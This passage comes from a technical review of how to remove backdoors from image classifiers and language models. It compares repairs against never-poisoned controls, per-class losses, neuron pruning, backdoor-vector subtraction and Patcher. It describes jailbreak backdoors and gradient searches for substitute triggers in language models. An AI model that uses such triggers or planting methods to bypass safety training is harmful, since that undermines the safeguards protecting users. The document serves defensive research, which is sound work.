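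*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests the network with the suspected backdoor components removed, then adds the reverse test, with the clean-task components removed, to find components that matter to both tasks. Another option is to rank units twice, by how much the trigger changes their activation (the measure Iwahana and colleagues used to check localisation) and by how much they contribute on clean inputs. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 5% of the units in the top 5% of one would also be in the top 5% of the other. A much larger share would be a warning against flipping those units.

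With a natural backdoor, the owner has to search for a trigger before running any of these tests. After zeroing units, it is worth retesting that trigger and searching again, because the network may no longer respond to the old trigger but still respond to another one just as small.

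## How much clean accuracy a repair costs: a never-poisoned control and class-by-class losses

Researchers usually measure the damage from a repair by the drop in clean accuracy, but two studies from 2026 show that this figure can mislead. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the same repair would also lower the accuracy of a network that was never poisoned. A small overall drop can also hide a large loss in one class.

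### Repairing a network that has no backdoor

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied the same repairs to backdoored networks and to their never-poisoned twins. A tare is the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents. Here it is the accuracy that the twin loses:

reported cost = backdoored network's accuracy before repair − its accuracy after repair

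tare = twin's accuracy before repair − its accuracy after repair

difference = reported cost − tare

Suppose a repair lowers a backdoored network's clean accuracy from 91% to 89%, and the same repair lowers a never-poisoned control's from 93% to 91.5%. The backdoored network loses 2 points, but the control loses 1.5 without having a backdoor to remove, so removing the backdoor accounts for only 0.5 points of the loss. Most studies attribute the full 2 points to removing the backdoor.

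The difference isn't exactly that cost either, because the twin usually starts higher. If another repair brings every network to about 91%, whatever its starting accuracy, the backdoored network loses nothing and the twin loses 2 points. The difference is then −2, even if the backdoor still works.

To test how much a lower starting accuracy can distort the difference, Xu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of never-poisoned networks in two ways and then repaired them. Mislabelling 3% of the training images lowered the starting accuracy by 1.21 points and produced a difference of −0.65. Training on a quarter fewer images lowered it by 1.12 points, but the difference was +0.25, too small to distinguish from zero. Any correction would depend on whether poisoning is more like mislabelling images or removing them, so they report the difference uncorrected. The poisoned network's lower starting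 accuracy doesn't affect the tare, which comes from the twin alone.

Most of the tests used BackdoorBench, a toolkit that runs many attacks and repairs under the same conditions. It doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so each BadNets twin had ten triggered images among its 50,000 training images. That was too few to plant a backdoor. In one twin the trigger worked 0.86% of the time, compared with 0.77% in a network that had never seen it. Twins with no triggered images gave tares within 0.35 points of those from the twins with ten.

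The table shows results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. Each row averages eleven pairs of networks, except the Neural Cleanse row, which averages eight. A negative accuracy loss is a gain.

| Repair | Reported cost | Tare (twin's loss) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
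| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-tuning did almost no harm to the never-poisoned twins. Fine-pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by about a percentage point, a loss that testing only the backdoored networks would miss because their accuracy rose slightly. I-BAU harmed the twins more than it harmed the backdoored networks.

The ANP figure probably understates the accuracy most owners would lose. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold by testing the repaired network on triggered images, which owners rarely have. In a network with no backdoor, a threshold chosen this way zeroes very little. When the threshold was chosen without triggered images, the never-poisoned twins lost 6.44 points of accuracy instead of 2.49.

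The tare matters most to an owner who doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor. If the probability of one is p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

At a probability of 10%, fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.22 points and fine-pruning lowers it by 0.92. At 90%, fine-tuning lowers it by 0.92 points and fine-pruning raises it by 0.09. The two methods have the same average effect at about 43%. This calculation applies only to BadNets, because Xu and colleagues found no reliable reversals of this kind for the WaNet or Blended attacks.

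Repairs can damage a clean network much more than the table shows. In *LoRA as Oracle*, NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks without a backdoor by an average of 20 to 31 points. Both studies gave the repairs 5% of the clean training data, so the difference must come from other settings.

Checking for a backdoor before repairing a network limits the loss of clean accuracy. The method in *LoRA as Oracle* includes such a check, which wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean networks as backdoored. Repairing those 12 lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, or about 0.7 points when averaged over all 48.

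Neural Cleanse also repairs a network only after finding a suspicious trigger. In separate tests, Xu and colleagues forced it to repair every twin, which lowered their clean accuracy by 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 for the backdoored networks. They explain that the search finds a small, real trigger in a backdoored network, and unlearning it changes little. In a clean network, the search can find only a large, diffuse pattern, and unlearning that harms normal recognition.

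Building a twin requires the training recipe and the original versions of the poisoned images. Researchers who lack the images can substitute another clean network trained with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning, the substitute's accuracy after repair was within 0.7 points of the twin's on average. For ANP and I-BAU, the average difference was at least 1.6 points, because their results vary too much between training runs for a single substitute to be enough.

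### A learning-rate setting that reversed the sign

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training usually lowers it over time so that the weights can settle. BackdoorBench never lowers it for three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), because the first reduction is scheduled after 100 passes through the data, when training ends. The original runs of these attacks used the same schedule but lasted 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

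The resulting networks are under-trained. Fine-tuning them for another 100 passes can raise their accuracy whether or not they have a backdoor, and the increase then looks like a benefit of the repair.

To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues trained twin WaNet and BadNets networks that differed only in which of the two schedules they used. They then repaired the twins by fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, all of which include further training. Each row of the table averages eleven twins, with losses in percentage points.

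| Attack | Learning rate during training | Twin's accuracy before repair | Loss, fine-tuning | Loss, fine-pruning | Loss, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never lowered (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
| WaNet | Lowered | 94.18% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets | Lowered (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets | Never lowered | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

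All three repairs raised the accuracy of the under-trained twins and lowered that of the fully trained ones, whichever attack's recipe the twins followed. This held in 131 of the 132 individual results. After fine-tuning, the average accuracy in all four rows was between 93.4% and 93.7%. The apparent loss of accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how accurate the network was before the repair.

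The backdoored WaNet networks showed the same effect. The three repairs raised their accuracy by an average of 3.07 points under BackdoorBench's schedule. When the learning rate fell during training, the gain was 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

The learning-rate schedule also affected whether the repairs worked. They removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 cases when the learning rate had fallen during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it hadn't. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate is 5% or less.

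The change of sign appeared again with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and in a VGG network. The twins did not always end at the same accuracy, and in the VGG networks they were still 1.72 points apart after repair. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one toolkit and from small photographs, though a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, gave a similar result.

### The dispute over TSBD's accuracy gain

Lin and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.36 points in clean accuracy for TSBD on CIFAR-10, but that average includes two under-trained networks. Xu and colleagues found that without those two, clean accuracy fell on average.

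They also ran TSBD's published code on WaNet networks with both schedules. TSBD raised the accuracy of the under-trained backdoored networks but not the fully trained ones. The under-trained twins, which had no backdoor to remove, still gained 1.11 points, 38% of the gain in the backdoored networks. The fully trained twins lost 2.59 points.

These results are good evidence against the claim that TSBD doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't contradict its low attack success rates. An owner whose network really is under-trained would benefit from the extra accuracy, but could probably get much of it from ordinary training.

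CGD, another repair, has the same problem. Its reported gain in clean accuracy against WaNet was 3.4 points. In the new tests, the under-trained twins gained 2.43 points, about two thirds as much as the backdoored networks, while the fully trained twins lost 0.41. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found only these two whose claim of no accuracy loss clearly depended on the under-trained networks.

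A common summary score makes such gains harder to notice. The defence effectiveness rating is

½ × (1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy)

where a negative drop counts as zero. A repair that lowers attack success by 95 points scores 0.975 if clean accuracy stays the same, and also if it rises by 3 points. On BackdoorBench's public results, the rule set a gain to zero in 13 of 15 cases with under-trained networks, but in none of 25 with networks that had started at a normal accuracy.

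### More clean data, and repairs that remove nothing

The accuracy lost to a repair also depends on how much clean data the owner has. Xu and colleagues repaired ten ResNet-18 networks and their twins with between 1% and 100% of the clean training data. Fine-pruning zeroed 30% of the channels in most layers and retrained the rest, while fine-tuning only retrained the network. The table shows how much accuracy the twins lost, in percentage points, and how often the same repair removed the BadNets backdoor. In two of the rows, one fine-pruning run did not finish.

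| Share of clean data | Twin's loss, fine-pruning | Backdoors removed, fine-pruning | Twin's loss, fine-tuning | Backdoors removed, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Zeroing lowers accuracy immediately, and the network recovers more of it with more data. These twins had no backdoor, yet their loss of 3.79 points is about as large as the highest loss reported in the original papers on five well-known defences. In a related test on a clean network, pruning to 60% sparsity and retraining lowered accuracy by 27.8 points with 1% of the data and by 1.1 points with all of it.

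Fine-tuning with 1% of the data reduced clean accuracy only slightly but removed no backdoors, probably because ten passes over 500 images hardly changed the network. A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean that a repair did very little.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with four attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, including Blended and LF. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 cases. Fine-tuning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.11 to 0.24 points, about as little as with BadNets, where it had removed the backdoor every time. The Blended trigger still worked 87.5% of the time on average after fine-tuning and 67.6% after NAD, but only 13.0% after fine-pruning.

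A ruined network can also pass as repaired if the only test is a limit on attack success. A network that guesses at random among ten classes outputs the attacker's chosen class only about a tenth of the time, and one that always outputs some other class never does. Xu and colleagues therefore also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its original value. An early version of their ANP test lacked this rule, and networks with 10% clean accuracy were counted as repaired.

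The researchers created all the backdoors in these tests. They did not test an attacker who knows about the twin comparison and designs the poison to distort it. They also tried the method on language models, but treat those results as exploratory.

### Losses in single classes

Even an accurate figure for the overall loss doesn't tell an owner which images the network now gets wrong. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the clean accuracy of each class before and after repair. For class c, they define the loss as

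D_c = max(0, accuracy on class c before repair − accuracy on class c after repair)

A class that improves has a loss of zero. The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail loss is the average D_c over the 20% of classes with the largest losses, which is two classes in CIFAR-10 and twenty in CIFAR-100. If two networks both have a worst-class loss of 30 points, but one has no other losses and the other has further losses of 28, 26 and 24, the second has a higher tail loss.

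If every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the per-class changes. A 30-point loss in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 3 points if there are ten classes, but only 0.3 points if there are a hundred. If another class gains 30 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Both effects can make a harmful repair look successful. Song and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-100 network that had an input-aware backdoor using D3, which pushes a network away from its backdoored weights. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. The tail loss averaged 11.1 points, so about twenty classes became noticeably less accurate while others improved.

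They tested six repairs on three datasets. Each repair could be run at several strengths, set for example by the number of training passes or the share of units to zero. They chose the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate of 10% or less, and only then looked at the separate classes. The losses therefore come from repairs that someone using the usual two measures would have chosen. The table shows the average changes for CIFAR-100 in percentage points.

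| Repair | BadNets: overall change | BadNets: tail loss | BadNets: worst class | WaNet: overall change | WaNet: tail loss | WaNet: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | 7.1 | 13.7 | +2.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.6 | 6.5 | 16.0 | −1.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| NAD | −9.0 | 22.0 | 30.3 | −3.1 | 13.9 | 19.0 |
| ANP | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 | +2.2 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| I-BAU | −4.6 | 17.3 | 29.0 | −1.5 | 11.7 | 24.5 |
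| D3 | −7.7 | 18.2 | 29.7 | −7.1 | 17.6 | 25.7 |

For both attacks, the worst class lost the least accuracy after fine-tuning. ANP caused the largest single-class loss in the table, 52 points, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Losses on CIFAR-10 were usually smaller. After fine-tuning against BadNets, for example, the worst class lost 2.6 points. On the German traffic signs, I-BAU against the input-aware attack raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but the worst class lost 25.2.

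Some loss in the worst class is likely by chance, because each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images. If a repair introduces ten errors and corrects ten others per class on average, random variation would make the worst of the hundred classes lose about 10 points. The losses of 9.0 and 13.7 points for fine-tuning may therefore be mostly noise, but chance is an unlikely explanation for losses of 25 or 52 points.

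In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the attacker's target class was not the class that lost the most accuracy in any run. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues divided the number of classes badly affected by both repairs by the number badly affected by either. The median was 0.22, where 1 would mean the same classes and 0 would mean no overlap.

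ANP was the main exception. The 52-point loss was in the target class, and so was the 16.7-point loss against WaNet. When ANP repaired the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the target class lost 15.5 points and the next worst class lost only 2.0. One would expect this if the zeroed units also help the network recognise real members of the target class. ANP is also the only one of the six repairs that doesn't retrain the network, so the remaining units aren't trained to compensate. However, the target class lost only 1 point when ANP was used against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-100.

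Similar hidden losses appeared with other target classes, in two other architectures and with clean-label attacks. They varied widely in size. After ANP repaired networks backdoored with WaNet on CIFAR-100, the tail loss was 2.6 points in a VGG network and 15.4 points in a PreActResNet18.

Song and colleagues used only one backdoored network for each setting and repeated the repair three times with different clean samples, so the results don't show how much the losses vary between separately trained networks. They limit their conclusions to image classification and leave groups smaller than a class to later work. They also had no never-poisoned controls, which are networks trained the same way but without the poisoned data. Retraining a control might shift accuracy between classes in much the same way, so comparing the two would show how much of the loss is specific to a backdoored network.

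### What this means for flipping

Neither study tested flipping, but both suggest that a fair comparison with fine-tuning would start from fully trained networks. Under-trained networks would give fine-tuning an advantage because it includes extra training and flipping doesn't. When Xu and colleagues shortened WaNet training in BackdoorBox, fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by 6.10 points, while pruning without retraining lowered it, as it did in fully trained twins. Flipping would probably lower it too.

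BDefects4NN did not apply the repair to never-poisoned networks either, so the accuracy that fine-tuning gained there is also uncertain.

The accuracy a never-poisoned network loses to flipping depends on how the method decides which units to flip. FeatureRE flips units only if its search finds a backdoor, so a clean network loses accuracy only after a false alarm. If that happened to one clean network in ten and flipping lowered its accuracy by 3 points, the average loss across clean networks would be 0.3 points. FLAIN has no such check and stops only when accuracy has dropped, so it would probably lower accuracy about as much if no client had attacked.

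Class-by-class testing is especially important for flipping. If zeroing the located units already lowers accuracy on the target class, as it often did with ANP, flipping them should lower it further, because flipping changes the score twice as much.

The published averages for flipping do not rule out large losses in individual classes. FeatureRE's flip lowered overall accuracy on the traffic signs by 0.6 points. If the whole loss came from one class of average size among the 43, accuracy on that class would fall by about 26 points. With ten classes of equal size, FLAIN's tolerance of 3.5 points would allow a loss of 35 points in one class before the server stopped.

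An owner can check for this by testing clean images of the suspected target class separately, but this takes more images than an overall test. FLAIN used 20 clean images per class, and in a set of that size one new error lowers the class's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

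## Language models: removing a few neurons, reversing a direction, or tuning on one failure

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are simple to measure in an image classifier because it picks one class from a fixed list. They are harder to measure in a language model, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. A correct answer may share few words with the reference answer, and a repaired model may still give the backdoored answer in slightly different words.

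The right way to score a repair also depends on what the backdoor does. A fixed-output backdoor makes the model give one set reply whenever the trigger appears, so researchers usually search the model's output for that reply. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model follow harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The replies vary, so a second language model has to judge whether each one is harmful and does what the prompt asked. Measuring the model's normal usefulness takes several tests, such as conversation and programming, because people use one model for many tasks.

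### DeCNIP: weakening about 0.1% of the neurons

DeCNIP is a repair for jailbreak backdoors that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the method first searches for a substitute:

1. Put three neutral tokens ("!!!") in front of a set of harmful requests.
2. Measure how far the model's output is from its output on harmless requests.
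3. Use the gradient to find replacement tokens that would shrink this difference, try a batch of single replacements and keep the best.
4. Save the tokens as a trigger if they make the model obey enough of the harmful requests, then continue the search.

The second step relies on the observation that adding the trigger to harmful requests moved their middle-layer activations toward those of harmless requests, as if the model no longer detected the harm.

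The substitutes look like gibberish ("Lighting derived!" is one), but in Llama-3.1-8B they worked 81.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.1% for the real triggers. However, the search counted a substitute as good enough if it reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate. Similar searches also find strings that jailbreak ordinary models, so without a comparison to an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the planted backdoor.

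DeCNIP locates the neurons by comparing each neuron's average activation on triggered harmful requests with its average on normal prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. It selects a neuron if both averages are positive and the triggered one is higher by more than a set amount and a set proportion. If these thresholds are 1 and 25%, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one that rises from 10 to 11.2 doesn't, because the increase is only 12%. Where activations can be negative, DeCNIP also selects neurons that change sign by more than the set amount, such as from 0.4 to −0.9. A neuron whose activation falls but stays positive, such as from 5 to 0.1, never qualifies, so the method can miss neurons that the trigger silences, including any that normally support a refusal.

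The repair then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1. The table shows averages over four attacks, including BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. GPT-4o assigned the conversation scores, which are out of ten, and the coding score is the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Conversation before | Conversation after | Coding before | Coding after |
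|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 9.4% | 6.38 | 6.19 | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.5% | 7.89 | 7.24 | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 4.4% | 8.33 | 8.08 | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 0.4% | 8.23 | 7.66 | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 2.1% | 7.27 | 7.09 | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Average attack success fell from 65.2% to 3.4%. Li and colleagues give the final figure as 2.9%, but their totals for two models don't match the individual results. With the original triggers instead of the substitutes, attack success fell to 2.5%. The models kept about 97% of their usefulness on average, though Llama-3.1 lost 8% of its conversation score. In Llama-2-70B, the only larger model, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

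Fine-tuning on safe answers had much less predictable results. It left attack success at 54.1% in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5 it lowered attack success to 1.2%, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 74.8% to 0.4%. As with the ruined image classifiers, measuring only attack success would not have revealed the damage.

### Zeroing the same neurons

Li and colleagues call their repair pruning, although it reduces each weight to a tenth of its value. They also tried other scaling factors, including zero. The table shows the results for one attack, whose trigger is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI".

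| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1: attack success | Llama-3.1: coding | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Shrinking the selected neurons' weights to a tenth of their original size removed most of the backdoor but almost none of the coding ability. Reducing them to zero destroyed the coding ability. This is hard to explain if the damage is proportional to the change in the weights. The selection may include a few neurons that the model needs at least in weakened form. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that masking as few as three neurons can make a model with billions of parameters collapse.

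Flipping changes the weights more than zeroing does, so flipping even a small share of neurons would probably ruin these models too, unless the owner first found the indispensable neurons and left them unchanged.

The structure of these models also changes how a flip works. A neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each calculated with its own incoming weights:

a = s(g·x) × (v·x)

Here x is the input, g and v are the two sets of weights, and s is a smooth activation function. Flipping the sign of the incoming weights v flips the sign of the activation, so it has the same effect as flipping the outgoing weights, unlike in a ReLU unit. Flipping both would cancel out and leave the backdoor unchanged.

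### Subtracting a backdoor direction

A language model's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across many neurons, and adding or subtracting it can strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trace backdoors to attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They score each head's contribution to the backdoor, then either zero the highest-scoring heads or build a "backdoor vector" from them.

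*SafeSeek* (2026) describes the score as the average effect of ablating a head on the backdoor's output. An independent replication that used the original code instead measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became on a clean prompt when the head was given its average activation from triggered prompts. Ablation tests whether a head is necessary for the backdoor, while the replication's method tests whether the head is enough to trigger it. When several heads carry the same signal, ablation can miss them, as it can miss redundant units in an image network, but the replication's method can still detect them.

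The vector is the sum of the chosen heads' average activations on triggered prompts. The repair adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + λ × backdoor vector

A positive λ strengthens the backdoor and a negative λ suppresses it. This is the closest repairs of language models have come to a sign flip, but it differs from one in making the same change on every prompt. Suppose activations extend 5 units along the backdoor direction on a triggered prompt and 0.1 units on a normal one.

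| Change | Triggered prompt | Normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.1 |
| Subtract a fixed vector 5 units long | 0 | −4.9 |
| Zero each prompt's own component | 0 | 0 |
| Flip each prompt's own component | −5 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the vector cancels the backdoor on the triggered prompt, as zeroing would, but it also pushes the normal prompt nearly 5 units the other way. To flip the direction, the owner would have to measure each prompt's component along it and subtract twice that amount. This would hardly affect the normal prompt because its component is small. Doubling λ instead would move the normal prompt to −9.9.

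### A reworded refusal counted as a cure

The replication tested both repairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Each model had a fixed-output backdoor that made it answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any request containing "Current year: 2024". The usual attack success rate is the share of answers that contain this exact reply. The replication added a second measure, for which another language model sorted the answers into four categories:

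- good: appropriate and accurate
- strange: appropriate, but with irrelevant material or small typing errors
- wrong: false, beside the point or contrary to an instruction
- refused: an explicit refusal or an invented excuse

In a check of 280 answers, the judging model was right 95.4% of the time, close to the human checker's 96.1%.

Zeroing 32 attention heads in Llama-2 lowered the usual attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2%, but about 99% of the answers were still refusals. In 58 of the 256 tests, the model had only changed its refusal to some version of "We are sorry".

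In Qwen2.5, zeroing attention heads restored some good answers, but it also produced more wrong ones and made the model start refusing harmless requests. Answers to prompts without the trigger got worse once two heads were zeroed, while the backdoor did not weaken until four were, so no number of heads weakened the backdoor without harming the model's other answers.

For the backdoor vector, the replication calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

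1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

A model scores 0 if it answers triggered prompts as well as it answers normal ones. The table shows each model's results at its best layer.

| Model | Reduction in usual attack success | Good answers after repair | Good answers expected | Behavioural attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
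| Llama-2-7B | 95% | 30.5% | 65.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 20.7% | 73.8% | 72.0% |

The usual measure for choosing where to intervene also gave the wrong layer. In Llama-2 it ranked layer 20 best, but when the vector was subtracted there, 69.5% of the repaired model's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 instead gave ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

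The behavioural rate doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the repair. If subtracting the vector makes the model write nonsense, the rate stays high even though the trigger no longer has its intended effect. An owner who wants a working model would count either outcome as a failure. The replication covered only two small models and one kind of backdoor, and it tested the zeroing on normal prompts but not the vector subtraction. It is still clear evidence that searching for one exact sentence can greatly overstate how well a repair worked.

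DeCNIP's results are less vulnerable to this problem because its judges assess what an answer does rather than its exact words. Also, when the backdoor is a jailbreak, refusing a triggered harmful request is the right response.

### Patcher: fine-tuning from one reported failure

A model's owner may first learn of a fault when a user reports one harmful answer, and may not know whether it came from a backdoor or an ordinary gap in safety training. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the single reported prompt and answer. It also requires access to the model's weights and a small clean set of prompts, by default 150 harmful and 150 harmless.

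Patcher looks for the cause in the prompt, not in the network's units. It calculates how surprising the reported answer is to the model:

L = −Σ log P(tⱼ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Here tⱼ is the answer's j-th token. The method then finds the gradient of L with respect to each prompt token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A large gradient means a small change to the embedding would greatly change the probability of the harmful answer. Finally, the method clusters the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. If six tokens score 2.4, 1.9, 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, it picks the first three.

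In tests with five attacks on four datasets, this step found 90% to 98% of the trigger's tokens. Of the tokens it picked, 81% to 91% belonged to the trigger.

The repair inserts the suspected trigger into the clean set's harmful prompts, at random positions but in its original order, and trains the model to refuse them. The full quantity to minimise is

refusal loss + change on untriggered harmful prompts + change on harmless prompts

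The refusal loss covers the harmful prompts with and without the trigger. The two "change" terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the next-token probabilities of the original and repaired models. They keep the repaired model close to the original where the original already behaved correctly. Training uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so it does not fine-tune individual units.

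In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from at least 91% to between 0% and 5%, and accuracy on the owner's task fell by at most five percentage points. Fine-tuning on the reported prompt with its trigger removed left attack success at 78% or more. The next table shows why each part of the objective matters when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The ranges cover the five attacks.

| Training | Attack success | Task accuracy |
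|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| Without triggered prompts | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Refusal loss only | 1–5% | 49% |
| Anchoring terms only | 92–98% | 92–93% |

Training on refusals without the triggered prompts barely weakened the backdoor, just as training on clean images often fails to correct a backdoor unit in an image network. Using the refusal loss alone removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to about that of guessing between two classes. With 50 clean prompts instead of 300, the full method left attack success at 7% to 10%.

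A report can reveal only the trigger it contains, so if the attacker has planted several, the owner may need a report for each. In one test with two kinds of trigger in the same prompt, Gao and colleagues ran the repair twice, because the first round might have found only the stronger one.

The evidence for repairing ordinary safety failures is much weaker. In models with no backdoor, harmful requests succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time before the repair, so there was little to correct. The clustering step always returns a high-scoring group, so it will find a "trigger" even when none exists, probably among the words of the harmful request. Training on those words may do no harm, since the model should refuse the request anyway, but it won't necessarily fix the cause of the failure. Against five ordinary jailbreak techniques, the repaired model's failure rate was 3% to 11%, only one percentage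 point lower than before.

Patcher also worked against fixed-output backdoors, with attack success of at most 1% after repair. But in those tests, Gao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's reply, so a model that gave a reworded version would have counted as repaired. Neither Gao's group nor Li's retrained the repaired models to see whether the backdoors returned.

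### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Ordinary jailbreaks exploit an inherent weakness in the model. In *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) repair it with Targeted Neuron Tuning, which fine-tunes only the neurons linked to a particular attack. The usual gradient methods for locating such neurons need a known correct answer, which open-ended text doesn't have, so Shi and colleagues calculate gradients from a measure of similarity instead.

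The repaired versions of several models gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, in some cases nearly 100%, while keeping their general abilities. Some of the neurons were "universal", meaning several kinds of attack exploited them, so a repair aimed at one attack might also help against others.

Shi and colleagues also found "interference neurons", which hindered the gain in safety when fine-tuned along with the rest. Adding more neurons to a repair can therefore make it worse. A possible reason is that adjusting interference neurons can be an easier way to fit the training examples, so the neurons that attacks exploit may change less than they need to.

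Mistakes in reasoning have been much harder to repair. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studies questions that a model gets wrong when they are reworded without changing their meaning. In Llama-3, fine-tuning three early layers, which hold 8.2% of the parameters, corrected 11.3% of the failures. Adding a direction, the average difference between activations on the original and reworded questions, corrected 12.2% without training. The same technique corrected 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Rank-one editing, which worked well on image networks that relied on irrelevant patches, had a net result of −1.1% in Qwen and often produced malformed text.

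Fine-tuning was no better than shifting a direction at repairing this inherent defect, and neither corrected many errors. Jailbreaks probably differ because a refusal is right for almost every harmful request, so a repair can teach one general response, while each reasoning error needs a different correct answer.

### Neurons with one main job

Whether an owner can change single neurons without side effects depends partly on how many jobs each neuron does. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, and argues against the usual view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

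These findings make neuron-level repair more plausible, but neither work tested it. Cammarata's estimate also treats positive and negative activations separately, which matters for flipping. If a neuron's positive activations supported a backdoor and its negative ones marked quotations, flipping its outgoing weights would reverse both effects, and zeroing them would remove both. A cleaner repair would change the neuron's output only when its activation is positive.

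A backdoor and normal work can share a neuron that has only one job. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion parameters whose backdoors, planted during pretraining, switch the output to another language. The attention heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two groups of ten heads, 0.43 would mean six in common. A head whose only job is to make the model write in French would serve both the trigger and an ordinary request for French, so removing it would harm both.

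Knowing what a unit does doesn't show that it controls the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies features, which are patterns that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. In late layers, a feature can score highly in a gradient-based search because it helps produce the final French text, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. The paper therefore treats these scores as supporting evidence and tests features directly by ablating or steering them.

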